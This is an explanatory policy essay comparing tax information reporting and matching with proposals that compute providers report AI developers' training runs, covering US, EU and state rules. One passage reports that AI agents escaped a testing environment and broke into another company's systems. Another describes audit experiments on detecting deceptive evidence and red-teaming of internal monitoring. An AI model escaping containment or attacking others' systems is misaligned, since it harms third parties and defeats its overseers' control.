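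The IRS has to rely on audits to check income that no third party reports, and audits have become rarer. NPR reported that audits of partnerships fell by 76 percent between 2023 and 2025. The IRS had 27,217 examination and collection employees at the end of fiscal year 2024 and 17,517 in January 2026, according to Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections*. Matching needs fewer people than auditing, so these cuts probably widen the difference in scrutiny between wage earners and business owners.

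### Two attempts to extend reporting

Congress and the Treasury tried to close part of this gap in 2021, starting with Form 1099-K, on which payment apps and online marketplaces report what their users receive. Platforms had to file it only for people with more than $20,000 in payments and more than 200 transactions in a year, so they did not have to report someone who made 150 sales worth $100,000 in total. In March 2021 Congress lowered the threshold to $600 and removed the minimum number of transactions.

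Marketplaces and their users objected to the burden. The form shows gross payments, so a person who sold an old sofa for less than it had cost would receive a tax form for money that wasn't taxable. Friends who split the rent through an app might receive one by mistake. Supporters replied that the form created no new tax, and that people who sold for a living already owed tax on their profits. A low threshold catches more hidden income, but it also produces many forms that don't correspond to any income.

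The IRS postponed the $600 rule twice and then planned to phase it in, starting with a $5,000 threshold for 2024. In July 2025 Congress restored the old threshold of $20,000 and 200 transactions. The same law raised the threshold for reporting payments to contractors from $600 to $2,000, beginning with payments made in 2026. Together, these changes left less reporting on small businesses than there was before the $600 rule.

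The second, more ambitious attempt came in May 2021, when the Treasury proposed that banks report each year the total amounts flowing into and out of nearly every account, with an exemption for accounts below $600. It expected the measure to raise about $460 billion over ten years, mainly from business owners whose deposits far exceeded their declared income.

Opponents called it surveillance of ordinary people not suspected of wrongdoing. They also doubted that the IRS could keep the data safe, and this fear grew that June when the news organization ProPublica began publishing stories based on leaked tax records. Banks objected to the cost of compiling the figures and feared losing customers. The Treasury replied that banks already reported interest, that they would add only annual totals, not individual transactions, and that the IRS would use the totals to choose better audit targets among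 high earners. Federal law also generally forbids disclosing tax return information, though the leak had shown that the law could fail to prevent it.

In October 2021 the administration raised the threshold to $10,000 and exempted wage deposits and federal benefits. These changes met part of the privacy objection but made the rule harder for banks to apply, since they would have to identify which deposits were wages. Democrats dropped the proposal from their spending bill later that month.

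The bank reports also had a technical weakness, which the privacy debate tended to obscure. Deposits include loans, gifts and transfers between a person's own accounts, so the totals would not have matched any line on a tax return. The IRS could have used them to decide whom to audit, but it would still have needed to do the audits. Similarly, if customers also rented chips for purposes other than training, a regulator could use each customer's total chip-hours to decide whom to inspect, but would still need to inspect them.

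In 2021, Congress did require brokers to report sales of digital assets such as cryptocurrency. That rule covered a narrower group than the bank proposal, which may be why it passed. Reports on large training runs would cover an even narrower group and contain no household financial information, so the privacy objection would be limited to trade secrets. However, compute providers would have to file these reports, and the banks that would have had to file under the 2021 proposal were among its most effective opponents.

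## The 2023 US executive order and the laws that now require developers to report

The United States came close to making compute providers report on some of their customers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required AI developers to report large training runs and directed the Commerce Department to propose reporting rules for cloud companies. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before Commerce finalized those rules. Laws in the European Union and several US states now require developers to disclose a good deal about themselves, but they don't require compute providers to report on developers.

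### Two reporting duties for different companies

The executive order (Federal Register, 2023) required developers to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. A developer had to describe its current and planned training and give the results of its red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. It also had to state who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and how it protected them.

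The order told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report any foreign customer that used their computers to train a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. Each report would have to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run.

Most large training runs would therefore have produced no more than one report. The table shows who would have reported a run on rented US chips under the order and Commerce's proposed rules for carrying it out.

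| Who trains the model | Developer reports | Provider reports |
|---|---|---|
| US company | Yes | No |
| Foreign company outside the US | No | Yes |
| US subsidiary training for a foreign parent | Yes | Probably |

Only the subsidiary's run would have given Commerce two reports to compare. For a domestic developer, there was nothing to match.

The mismatch probably arose because the two duties rested on different legal powers. Commerce collected developers' reports under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government survey American industry for national defense purposes. The cloud rules relied on emergency powers that presidents had invoked against foreign hackers. The rules were meant to identify foreigners renting American chips, not to check American developers' reports.

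The order also required anyone who owned a very large computing cluster to report it. Since many cluster owners rent out chips, this duty came closest to third-party reporting on domestic developers. But owners had to report only the cluster's location and total capacity, not the names of their customers. Without names, the government could not match these reports to individual developers, just as the IRS could not match an employer's total payroll to individual workers' tax returns.

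Some large runs would not have involved a reportable cluster. The cluster threshold was 10^20 operations per second, or 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15. At 40 percent utilization, those chips would complete a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. Half as many chips would fall below the threshold and could complete the same run in 58 days. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the provider's duty also applied only to runs on clusters that met the threshold, so a foreign customer could have stayed below it by using a smaller cluster for longer.

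### The Commerce Department's two proposals

In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that also administers export controls, proposed its rule for cloud companies in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule would have required a provider to report a foreign customer's training run within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it, whereas employers file W-2s after the year has ended.

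The provider's report would have included the customer's name, address and means of payment, the expected start and end dates, the type of chip and the estimated number of operations. That estimate corresponds to the wage in box 1 of a W-2, but an employer works out the wage itself, whereas a provider that had to report before a run was finished would probably have asked the customer for the estimate. The provider would also have had to describe how the customer protected its model weights and whether anyone had gained unauthorized access to them in the past four years, which only the customer was likely to know. Those parts of the third-party report would in effect have been self-reported by the customer.

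BIS anticipated some ways reports might be missed. A provider could not have avoided the duty to report by staying ignorant of the facts, because the definition of knowledge included awareness that something was highly probable. A training run that grew past the threshold after it started would have become reportable at that point. The rule also covered a provider that invested in a foreign developer partly with computing credits.

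The maximum civil penalty was the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours at 40 percent utilization, which would cost $140 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. A provider that failed to report such a run could therefore have faced a fine of up to $280 million, far more than almost any tax penalty for a missing information return.

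Customer identification was the weaker part. Providers would have had to collect basic details from all customers, but verify the identities only of foreign customers and of anyone who controlled them or owned at least 25 percent of them. A foreign developer that passed as American could have avoided both the identity check and the training report. Some commenters on an earlier version thought malicious actors would know how to get around identity checks altogether.

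Others warned BIS that foreign customers might move to providers outside the United States if BIS restricted their access. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen supported the identity checks but urged BIS to delay the training reports until allies had adopted complementary rules. Their advice is consistent with Danish cryptocurrency investors' shift to foreign exchanges.

In September 2024 BIS proposed a permanent reporting system for developers and cluster owners in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Each quarter, a US company would have had to tell BIS about any training run above 10^26 operations that was under way or planned to start within six months. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. In later quarters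 when the company had nothing new to report, it would have had to confirm this to BIS, until it had done so seven quarters in a row.

Reporting planned runs would have solved the IRS's timing problem, since the government would have known about a run before it began. The proposal also counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, but it did not settle whether to count the calculations that chips repeat to save memory.

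BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that the new survey would take respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, which would have been a small burden for companies that spend more than $100 million on a single training run.

The proposal did not provide for routine matching, but BIS could still have checked what developers reported. The Defense Production Act allows the government to inspect the books and premises of "any person" and to take sworn testimony. BIS could presumably have used that power to ask a developer's cloud company for its records. But it would have needed a reason to ask, and it might not have had one without a second report to compare with the developer's.

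*Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024) asked BIS to create two other sources of information, a chip registry to track large concentrations of hardware and a confidential reporting channel for developers' employees. A registry would show who had enough chips for a large training run, but not how they had used them. Employees would know about runs on the company's own chips as well as on rented ones, so they could report runs that compute providers would not know about.

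### What survived the revocation

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By then the Commerce Department had sent one mandatory survey, in January 2024, to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop models the order covered. The answers are confidential, so outsiders cannot judge their accuracy.

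Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the order nonetheless showed that reporting by cloud providers is feasible. The survey shows only that a government can require reports from developers. The duty on cloud companies to report training runs was proposed but never adopted.

In June 2026, Trump signed a new order that sets up a voluntary review of new models. Developers who take part give the government up to 30 days to examine a model before they release it to other trusted partners. Whether the review covers a model depends on a classified test of the model's cyber capabilities, not on its training compute. The Congressional Research Service notes that the review could have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

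### California's attempt to cover domestic customers

California's legislature passed *SB 1047* in 2024, which would have filled the gap in the federal order. It would have required operators of computing clusters to identify every customer, foreign or domestic, that used enough computing to train a covered model. The final version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

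The operator would have had to record the customer's means of payment and business purpose and assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. It would have had to repeat the assessment each time the customer used that much computing. It would also have had to keep the records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request.

These records would have covered domestic developers. Unlike W-2s, they would have reached the government only if the attorney general asked for them, and they would have contained the operator's view of the customer's intentions rather than a count of operations. They might still have deterred some false statements, because a developer would have known that someone else was keeping a record. The bill limited the operator's fine for a first violation to $50,000, a tiny fraction of the penalty BIS had proposed for a large unreported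 run.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he criticized its thresholds because smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones or more so. He also objected, in a passage quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), that the bill would apply strict standards to a large system's most basic functions. He thus considered compute both too narrow and too broad as a test of risk. Neither objection concerned the records that cluster operators would have kept, yet SB 53, the law he signed a year later, does not require operators to keep them.

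### What developers now have to disclose

The European Union's AI Act has the lowest general threshold and makes training compute itself reportable. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. The developer must also keep technical documentation that includes the training compute and provide this to the Commission's AI Office on request.

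SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take a similar approach and both take effect on January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

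Several of these laws concern what developers do with models inside the company. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes those duties and the EU's code of practice, which explains how developers can comply with the Act. The table lists the main disclosures and shows whether a compute provider could confirm them.

| Law | What the developer discloses | Could a compute provider confirm it? |
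|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | That a model has crossed or will cross 10^25 operations | Roughly |
| EU AI Act | Training compute, in documentation available on request | Roughly |
| EU AI Act and code | Risk assessments and how the model has been used | No |
| EU AI Act and code | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days | Rarely |
| California SB 53 | A public framework for managing catastrophic risk | No |
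| California SB 53 | Quarterly summaries of risk from internal use | No |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Rarely |
| New York RAISE Act | A public framework and quarterly internal-use summaries | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | Rarely |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar disclosures, with yearly audits from 2028 | No |

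A provider might notice an incident if someone broke into its data center or if a customer's model attacked its network. Otherwise it cannot see what a model does or how it performs in safety tests.

Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose what share of the computing used to run their models goes to internal work. That share is closer to what a provider measures, because a developer could express it in chip-hours. But the same chips may process requests from both employees and paying customers, and a provider normally can't tell these requests apart.

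SB 53 doesn't require a developer to disclose how much compute it used, so in California a provider's report could show only whether the law applies. That would still be useful if a developer had never filed anything, just as information returns help the IRS with people who don't file a tax return.

The duties in the table still leave out some serious events. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this, because the law defines critical safety incidents narrowly. Third-party reporting cannot fix this kind of gap, because there is no required statement for a second report to check.

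The state laws may also face a federal challenge. A December 2025 executive order directed the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws that might unconstitutionally compel developers to disclose information (Federal Register, 2025). A state law requiring compute providers to report on their customers could face similar scrutiny.

### Why a threshold creates different incentives from a tax

Tax generally rises with income, so a taxpayer saves a little more with each undeclared dollar. Training compute, however, only determines whether a developer has certain duties. A developer just above the threshold has the same duties as one that used ten times as much compute, so a developer gains nothing by understating its compute unless the false figure falls below the threshold.

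The earlier model of tax evasion needs only a small change to fit this case. Let B be what a developer saves by avoiding the duties, F the penalty for a false report and p the chance that the regulator discovers it. A developer that the regulator catches must take on the duties after all and pay the penalty, so

expected gain = B − p(B + F)

On average, misreporting saves a developer money if p, the chance of discovery, is less than B/(B + F), where B is the amount saved by misreporting and F is the fine. Suppose the duties would cost a developer $5 million. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, so if that were the only penalty, misreporting would save money unless the chance of discovery exceeded 83 percent. The EU can fine a developer 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models,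 block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million, and a 2 percent chance of discovery would be enough to deter it. These calculations leave out lawsuits and damage to the company's reputation, which could easily matter more than New York's fine.

The further a developer is above the threshold, the more it has to hide. A developer that used 10^27 operations would have to hide 90 percent of them to fall below 10^26, and even a rough estimate from a provider's bill would expose that. But a developer that used 1.1 × 10^26 would need to hide only about 9 percent, which it could do by claiming that its chips had run at 36 percent utilization instead of 40. Matching would therefore be least reliable for developers just above the threshold, who could misreport most easily. A regulator could reduce the problem by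 requiring developers to report at a level well below the threshold at which more burdensome duties begin.

SB 1047 would have made compute somewhat more like income. For violations that caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the bill would have capped a developer's fine at 10 percent of the market price of the compute used to train the model, and at 30 percent for later violations. For the $140 million training run in the earlier example, the caps would have been $14 million and $42 million. A developer facing such a fine would have had a reason to understate its compute by any amount, because a lower figure would have lowered the cap.

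### Compute as a proxy for risk

A tax authority wants to know a taxpayer's income itself, whereas a regulator that asks about training compute usually wants to know how dangerous a model is. The regulator uses compute because danger is much harder to measure, so even a perfectly accurate compute report leaves out most of what it wants to know.

The federal order accounted for part of the problem by setting a lower threshold for biological models. Sastry and colleagues also list progress in algorithms and hardware among the limits of compute-based rules. Better algorithms let a developer produce an equally capable model with less compute, so a fixed threshold gradually misses models it would once have caught.

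A fixed threshold can also become too broad. Ansari reports that the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in about 20 months, so the EU's threshold soon covers models well behind the leaders. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26 and review it regularly. The Act allows the Commission to change the threshold but has no automatic formula for doing so. Exceeding the threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk, which a developer can contest.

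Training compute also doesn't measure what happens after training. Charnock and colleagues note that a model can become much more capable when it uses more compute on each task. Ansari warns that developers may get around thresholds by training a small model on a larger one's outputs, or by dividing training between providers.

Despite these weaknesses, training compute is a reasonable way to pick out the companies that a regulator should examine, and a provider can check it without seeing anyone's code. But a regulator would learn far less about a model's safety from two matching compute figures than a tax agency learns about a worker's tax from a matching W-2.

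### Whether developers have reason to misreport

Charnock and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to mislead in their reports. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish how it assesses and manages the risks of using its models internally. If its claims later prove false, regulators and others can use the written record against it.

The argument concerns reports on internal use, but it applies to training compute too. A large developer would gain little by denying that it had crossed 10^26 operations, because its products and spending are public and few people would believe it. It would also risk a scandal to avoid duties it may already perform voluntarily, since many developers publish test results and safety policies.

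A written record deters lying only if contrary evidence is likely to emerge. Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if no outsider can check. Training compute is easier to check because the provider has billing records and many employees know roughly how large a run was. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, so one of those employees might come forward. But a developer that trains on its own chips has no outside provider with billing records, and a regulator that waits for a whistleblower may learn about a run years after the model's release.

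Incentives also differ between developers. A little-known company just above a threshold may find the duties expensive and think nobody is watching. A developer preparing a secret model may worry more about competitors than about the cost. Charnock and colleagues warn that details of a company's compute can reveal a new training run long before release. That gives the developer a reason to resist public disclosure, but less reason to withhold the figures from a regulator that keeps them confidential, as BIS proposed to do. If a future law limited how much compute a developer could use, developers would have a much stronger incentive to hide some of it.

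Public evidence on the accuracy of compute reports is thin. Charnock and colleagues discuss misreporting as a possibility but give no example of a developer misstating its training compute. Ansari criticizes the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom for relying on developers' own compute figures without an independent technical means of verifying them. A false figure would probably go unnoticed under such a system, so a lack of known cases is weak evidence that misreporting is rare. Danish and American tax officials used random audits to estimate how much income people hide, but no comparable measurement exists for compute reporting.

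### Auditing developers directly

The IRS relies on matching partly because it cannot audit everyone. A regulator with perhaps 15 companies to oversee could audit all of them every year. Its auditors could examine training logs and safety tests, which would cover far more of the disclosures in the table than a provider's report could.

How much outside investigators learn depends on what the company lets them see. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation after the Hugging Face break-in was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. A tax examiner working under such terms would probably find little that the taxpayer wanted to hide.

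Goyal and colleagues also tested what auditors need in order to detect false evidence. They trained 1,500 small models and simulated a developer that answered an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Access to the models' internal calculations mattered more for detecting the substitution than additional queries or a more powerful auditing tool. The reverse was true for measuring whether a model treated two groups differently. The models in both tests were far simpler than commercial ones, so the exact results may not carry over. Still, an auditor who sees only what the developer chooses to provide may miss a deception even after extensive testing.

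Where developers have allowed more access, outsiders have found problems. Charnock and colleagues describe how a researcher from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also given METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment. This access was voluntary, so a developer with something to hide could refuse it.

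A legal duty to undergo audits would remove that choice, but the auditors might not be independent. Under SB 1047, each developer would have hired its own auditor. The auditor would have had access to unredacted material and could have been fined for knowingly misrepresenting something important. But an auditor who hopes to be rehired has a reason to be lenient that an IRS examiner lacks. Goyal and colleagues describe a related tradeoff between having a few evaluators who work inside a company with extensive access and having more outside auditors who are more independent but see less.

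A well-designed audit is clearly better than a compute provider's report for checking the safety of a known developer's models, because the provider can say almost nothing about their safety. Audits are weaker at finding a training run that the developer left out of its records. An auditor with a list of the developer's chip rentals could look for missing runs, much as Danish examiners used third-party reports to look for missing income. Such a list would matter even more for a company that never told the regulator it was above the threshold, because no one would otherwise know to audit it.

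## Ecuador's notices to firms and US card-payment reports

Most of the evidence that matching works comes from wages, which an employer reports as one complete figure. Companies pay tax on profit, which is revenue minus costs, and third parties rarely report all of either. Ecuador tried matching on companies in 2011 and 2012, when it sent them notices about revenue they had apparently left out. In *Dodging the Taxman*, Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) found that most companies ignored the notice. Those that declared more revenue also raised their declared costs by 96 cents for each extra dollar of revenue.

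### How the tax authority estimated revenue

Ecuadorian companies file monthly value-added tax returns. To deduct their purchases, they must list what they bought from each supplier, along with the supplier's tax number. The tax authority could estimate a company's sales to other businesses by adding up what its customers reported buying from it. The study's measure is the larger of this total and the company's card sales, plus exports and bank interest.

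Third-party reports usually understate a company's revenue, because nobody reports cash sales to consumers. Even so, 24 percent of corporate returns for 2009 and 2010 declared less revenue than third parties had reported. Companies had little reason to be careful in filing them, because the tax authority had compared the figures only in special cases, such as audits of large companies.

The authority e-mailed almost 8,000 notices asking for amended returns, mainly to companies with large discrepancies and a lot of tax at stake. For 2008, it told companies only that it had found more revenue than they had declared. For 2009 and 2010, it gave its own figure next to the company's. Companies that received no notice almost never amended old returns, so Carrillo and colleagues could treat a notified company's original return as a good guide to what it would have reported without the notice. Because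 the notices concerned past years, companies could change what they reported but not their actual sales.

### Notices that companies ignored

Only 19 percent of notified companies amended their returns for 2008, 11 percent for 2009 and 16 percent for 2010. Some never saw the notice, since about 7 percent of the e-mails in the later rounds bounced and others probably went to people who had left the company. Companies also had little to fear. Under Ecuadorian law, the tax authority could prosecute a company for failing to amend only if the notice had been delivered by hand, and the authority had chosen e-mail to save money. Companies with large discrepancies were about as likely to reply as those with small ones.

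In the Danish model, detection leads automatically to repayment and a penalty. Carrillo and colleagues define p more strictly, as the probability that the authority both catches a company and punishes it. Ecuador's authority had told these companies that it had caught them, yet most apparently still judged p to be low.

If every company in the 2009 and 2010 rounds had accepted the authority's figure and changed nothing else, Ecuador would have collected another $193 million. The companies that replied accounted for only about $23 million of that. Their extra costs offset most of this amount, and the notices brought in about $2 million. Companies that didn't reply therefore accounted for much more of the shortfall than the extra costs did. The $193 million is probably more than the companies owed, because it assumes that none of them had further costs to deduct.

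### The arithmetic for a $10,000 discrepancy

When the notice included the authority's estimate, companies that raised their reported revenue added 93 cents per dollar of discrepancy, and more than a third of those that amended their returns matched the estimate exactly. When the notice didn't include the estimate, companies added only 36 cents per dollar. The estimate was a minimum, so a company that reported much less was probably still hiding revenue.

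The table applies these averages to a company notified of a $10,000 discrepancy. Ecuadorian companies must distribute 15 percent of their profit to employees, and at the time they paid 25 percent tax on the rest.

| | Company accepts the figure and changes nothing else | Average response |
|---|---|---|
| Extra revenue | $10,000 | $9,300 |
| Extra costs | $0 | $8,928 |
| Extra profit | $10,000 | $372 |
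| Employees' share | $1,500 | $56 |
| Extra taxable profit | $8,500 | $316 |
| Extra tax | $2,125 | $79 |

The authority collects less than 4 percent of the amount its own figure suggested. Only about one in eight notified companies both replied and raised its reported revenue, so the average yield across all companies with such a discrepancy would be about $10.

### Why misreporting moves to the unverified line

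Carrillo and colleagues explain the response by assuming that the authority judges whether a return looks plausible. A profit of $100 is more believable on revenue of $1,000 than on revenue of $1 million. The chance of being caught and punished therefore falls as the reported profit rate rises:

p = p(reported profit ÷ reported revenue)

Without matching, a company that has decided to declare a profit of $10,000 does best to declare little revenue and few costs, because the same profit on less revenue is a higher profit rate. It may even leave out real costs. Once matching begins, declaring less revenue than third parties have reported raises p to its maximum. If that maximum is still low, the company may do nothing. If it amends its return, it declares exactly the revenue that third parties reported and then chooses its costs again, which, with revenue fixed, is the same as choosing its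 declared profit.

How much of the extra revenue a company offsets by reporting higher costs depends on what makes the tax authority suspicious. Suppose a company has declared revenue of 100 and costs of 90, and third parties then report that its revenue was 150.

| What makes the authority suspicious | New costs | New profit | Share of extra revenue offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| A low profit | 140 | 10 | 100% |
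| A low profit rate, so the company keeps its rate at 10 percent | 135 | 15 | 90% |
| Any cost above the 90 that third parties confirm | 90 | 60 | 0% |

If suspicion depends only on declared profit, the best profit to declare is the same whatever the revenue, so the company fully offsets any extra declared revenue with extra declared costs. *Does credit-card information reporting improve small-business tax compliance?* (Slemrod, Collins and colleagues, 2017) shows this with a similar model. If suspicion depends on the profit rate, the company usually has to declare some extra profit, although Carrillo and colleagues note that for some shapes of p it would raise its declared costs by more than its declared revenue. The offset disappears if third parties report every cost. It can also disappear if claiming another dollar of costs becomes much riskier as declared revenue grows.

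Companies in Ecuador that amended their returns almost entirely offset the revenue they added, reporting 96 cents in additional costs for each additional dollar. Their original returns had declared profits of about 5 percent of revenue on average, and they declared about 4 percent on the added revenue.

### Card-payment reports in the United States

The United States introduced Form 1099-K in 2011, a decade before the dispute over its $600 threshold. Both card companies and payment apps file the form, which leaves out a business's expenses and cash sales.

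Slemrod and colleagues studied the tax returns of all US sole proprietors from 2004 to 2012. About 5 percent of them received a 1099-K for 2011. These businesses had been growing faster than others for years, so comparing them with businesses that received no form would have been misleading. The researchers instead compared recipients whose forms showed close to 100 percent of the receipts they declared with recipients whose forms showed less than 50 percent, and allowed for each group's earlier growth.

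The design is weaker than an experiment because a business partly determines its own share by deciding what to declare. But when the researchers ran the same comparison for 2007 to 2010, before the form existed, they found no significant effects.

Declared receipts did not visibly jump in 2011 across all recipients. The change was concentrated among businesses that declared receipts equal to the amount on the form. The form raised their declared receipts by about 20 percent and their declared expenses by about 17 percent, but barely changed their net income. The study's summary gives different figures for this group, up to 24 percent for receipts and up to 13 percent for expenses.

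The US offset is hard to compare with Ecuador's in percentage terms because expenses start from a smaller base than receipts. Given this group's 2010 averages, a 20 percent increase in receipts and a 17 percent increase in expenses imply that higher expenses offset about 70 cents of each extra dollar of receipts. Average receipts rose by about $19,500 and average expenses by about $17,900, which implies an offset of 92 cents, but those figures include ordinary growth. The US offset was therefore large, but its size is less certain than Ecuador's.

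Two kinds of business seem to have responded to the forms. Some made nearly all their sales through the payments the form covered. Among businesses that received forms only from payment networks such as PayPal, 42 percent declared receipts within 5 percent of the reported amount in 2012, compared with 6 percent of those that received forms only from card companies. Others probably took a lot of cash and used the form as a guide to how little they could safely declare. Nail salons and beauty salons were the most common businesses among those whose declared receipts matched the form, and a salon whose declared receipts equal its card sales has apparently declared no cash.

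Only about 9 percent of recipients in 2011, and 11 percent in 2012, declared receipts within 5 percent of the amount on the form. That small share helps explain why the form had no visible effect on the total.

The form did better at getting non-filers to file. Slemrod and colleagues estimate that 30 percent of the businesses that matched it exactly filed a business return because of it. But some of these returns produced no tax. Among new filers who received the form, 4.3 percent declared expenses exactly equal to their receipts, about four times the rate among all sole proprietors.

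### Whether the extra costs were false

A company that has hidden real costs to look small has good reason to claim them once its revenue is known. Some Ecuadorian companies had evidently left out real costs, since 26 percent of returns declared lower costs than third parties had reported. Companies that owe no tax have little to gain from listing every cost, but the same was true of 5 percent of the returns with tax due.

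If all the extra costs were real, the companies had been declaring roughly the right profit before the notices, which led them to correct two errors that had canceled each other out. If all the extra costs were false, the companies evaded about as much tax after the notices as before. The tax authority would have collected the same small amount in either case.

Carrillo and colleagues can largely rule out carelessness. Of the companies that raised their revenue, 38 percent had originally declared none, which is hard to do by accident. If a company had forgotten part of its business, its profit rate on that part should have been similar to its rate on the rest, but the correlation between the two rates was −0.01. Companies most often added costs under "Other Administrative Costs", which the authority would find hard to check, and they did not have to send any documents with the amended return.

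This is strong evidence of intent but weaker evidence about whether the costs existed. A company might deliberately conceal both revenue and costs, then admit to both, and it might naturally put real but poorly documented costs in a vague category. Carrillo and colleagues conclude only that at least some of the costs were probably fake. To find out how many, the tax authority would have had to conduct full audits, and matching was supposed to avoid that expense.

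The American evidence has the same gap, because Slemrod and colleagues had no audit results. The increase was concentrated in "Other Expenses", another vague category. One innocent explanation would be that higher receipts let businesses use deductions capped at their income. The researchers could reject this because claims for home offices, the most likely example, did not rise unusually. Another possible explanation is that the form overstates taxable receipts by including refunds and sales tax, so an honest business might declare the full amount and deduct the difference. The researchers doubt that such adjustments explain most of the increase, but they cannot rule them out.

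### When Ecuador challenged costs instead

Ecuador later found firms claiming costs that were certainly false, because the purchases had never taken place. In *Ghosting the Tax Authority*, Carrillo, Donaldson and colleagues (2023) studied 811 "ghost firms" that sold invoices for such purchases. In 2015 nearly 5 percent of the firms in their data used ghost invoices to claim deductions, and these invoices made up 14 percent of those firms' purchases on average. Clients reported more than twice as many ghost purchases in December as in a typical month in the first half of the year. By December a company can estimate its annual profit and work out how many invoices it needs.

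Ghost firms are hard to pursue because they disappear and return under new names, so from 2016 the tax authority wrote to their customers. It sent 2,382 notices to 1,589 companies, telling them how much in ghost purchases it had found and asking them to amend their returns to remove those purchases. Again, about three quarters of the notices did not lead to an amended return within 90 days. Companies that did amend cut the kinds of costs that had included ghost purchases by 98 cents for each dollar in the notice. Some also raised other reported costs, such as labor and inventory, so total reported costs fell by only 72 cents per dollar. The companies did not systematically lower their reported revenue to compensate.

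These notices led companies to report another $20.6 million in tax, about ten times what the revenue notices had raised, although the authority sent less than a third as many. This may be partly because the authority picked companies with large ghost deductions. The accusation was also more serious, because using fake invoices is a crime. The framework suggests that companies also had less room to shift their misreporting to revenue, because customers' purchase lists already set a minimum for it.

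Companies in other countries besides Ecuador and the United States also seem to offset higher reported revenue with higher reported costs. Carrillo, Donaldson and colleagues cite five other studies in which authorities pressed companies to report revenue more truthfully and many then reported much higher costs.

### What has to be verified

A government can reduce misreporting by changing what it taxes. Carrillo and colleagues suggest allowing only deductions that are easy to verify. A government could also tax revenue instead of profit, which makes false costs useless but penalizes businesses with high real costs. Both approaches make the tax base harder to misreport but create some unfairness or inefficiency.

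Matching can also help auditors even when it raises little tax. In the United States, a business generally has to prove its expenses, whereas an examiner has to find hidden cash sales. Slemrod and colleagues point out that audits might therefore uncover more of the evasion if businesses switch from hiding receipts to inflating expenses. That benefit depends on the tax authority having enough auditors.

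Third-party reports make a final figure accurate only if they cover every line that determines it, or if the authority can audit the lines they leave out. The authority must also be able to penalize those who ignore a mismatch.

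## The proposal that compute providers measure and report customers' training

A compute provider's billing records show how many chips a developer rented and for how long, so they can be used to check that part of the developer's own account. Since 2023, researchers have proposed several ways to use such records to oversee developers. The records are good evidence of the most computing a customer could have done, but much weaker evidence of how much went into one model, which is the quantity that legal thresholds refer to.

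### From identity checks to usage reports

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed a scheme based on the rules that make banks identify their customers. A provider would verify the identity of any customer whose computing was going to cross a threshold. They suggested setting the threshold near the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. If it was unclear how much computing a customer would need, the provider would keep a running total of the customer's chip-hours, with warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the identity check would lose access.

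Egan and Heim expected customers to surprise a provider only rarely. Anyone who needs thousands of scarce chips usually has to negotiate with a sales team, and they thought most customers would be either far below or far above the threshold. The provider would keep records on every customer above the threshold but report to the government only those that fitted a high-risk profile, such as a company with unexplained funding or strong links to a country of concern. An ordinary domestic developer would therefore pass the identity check without the provider reporting it to the government.

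A year later, Heim and colleagues argued that a provider could also estimate how much computing a customer had done, which they call compute accounting, and what kind of work it was, which they call workload classification.

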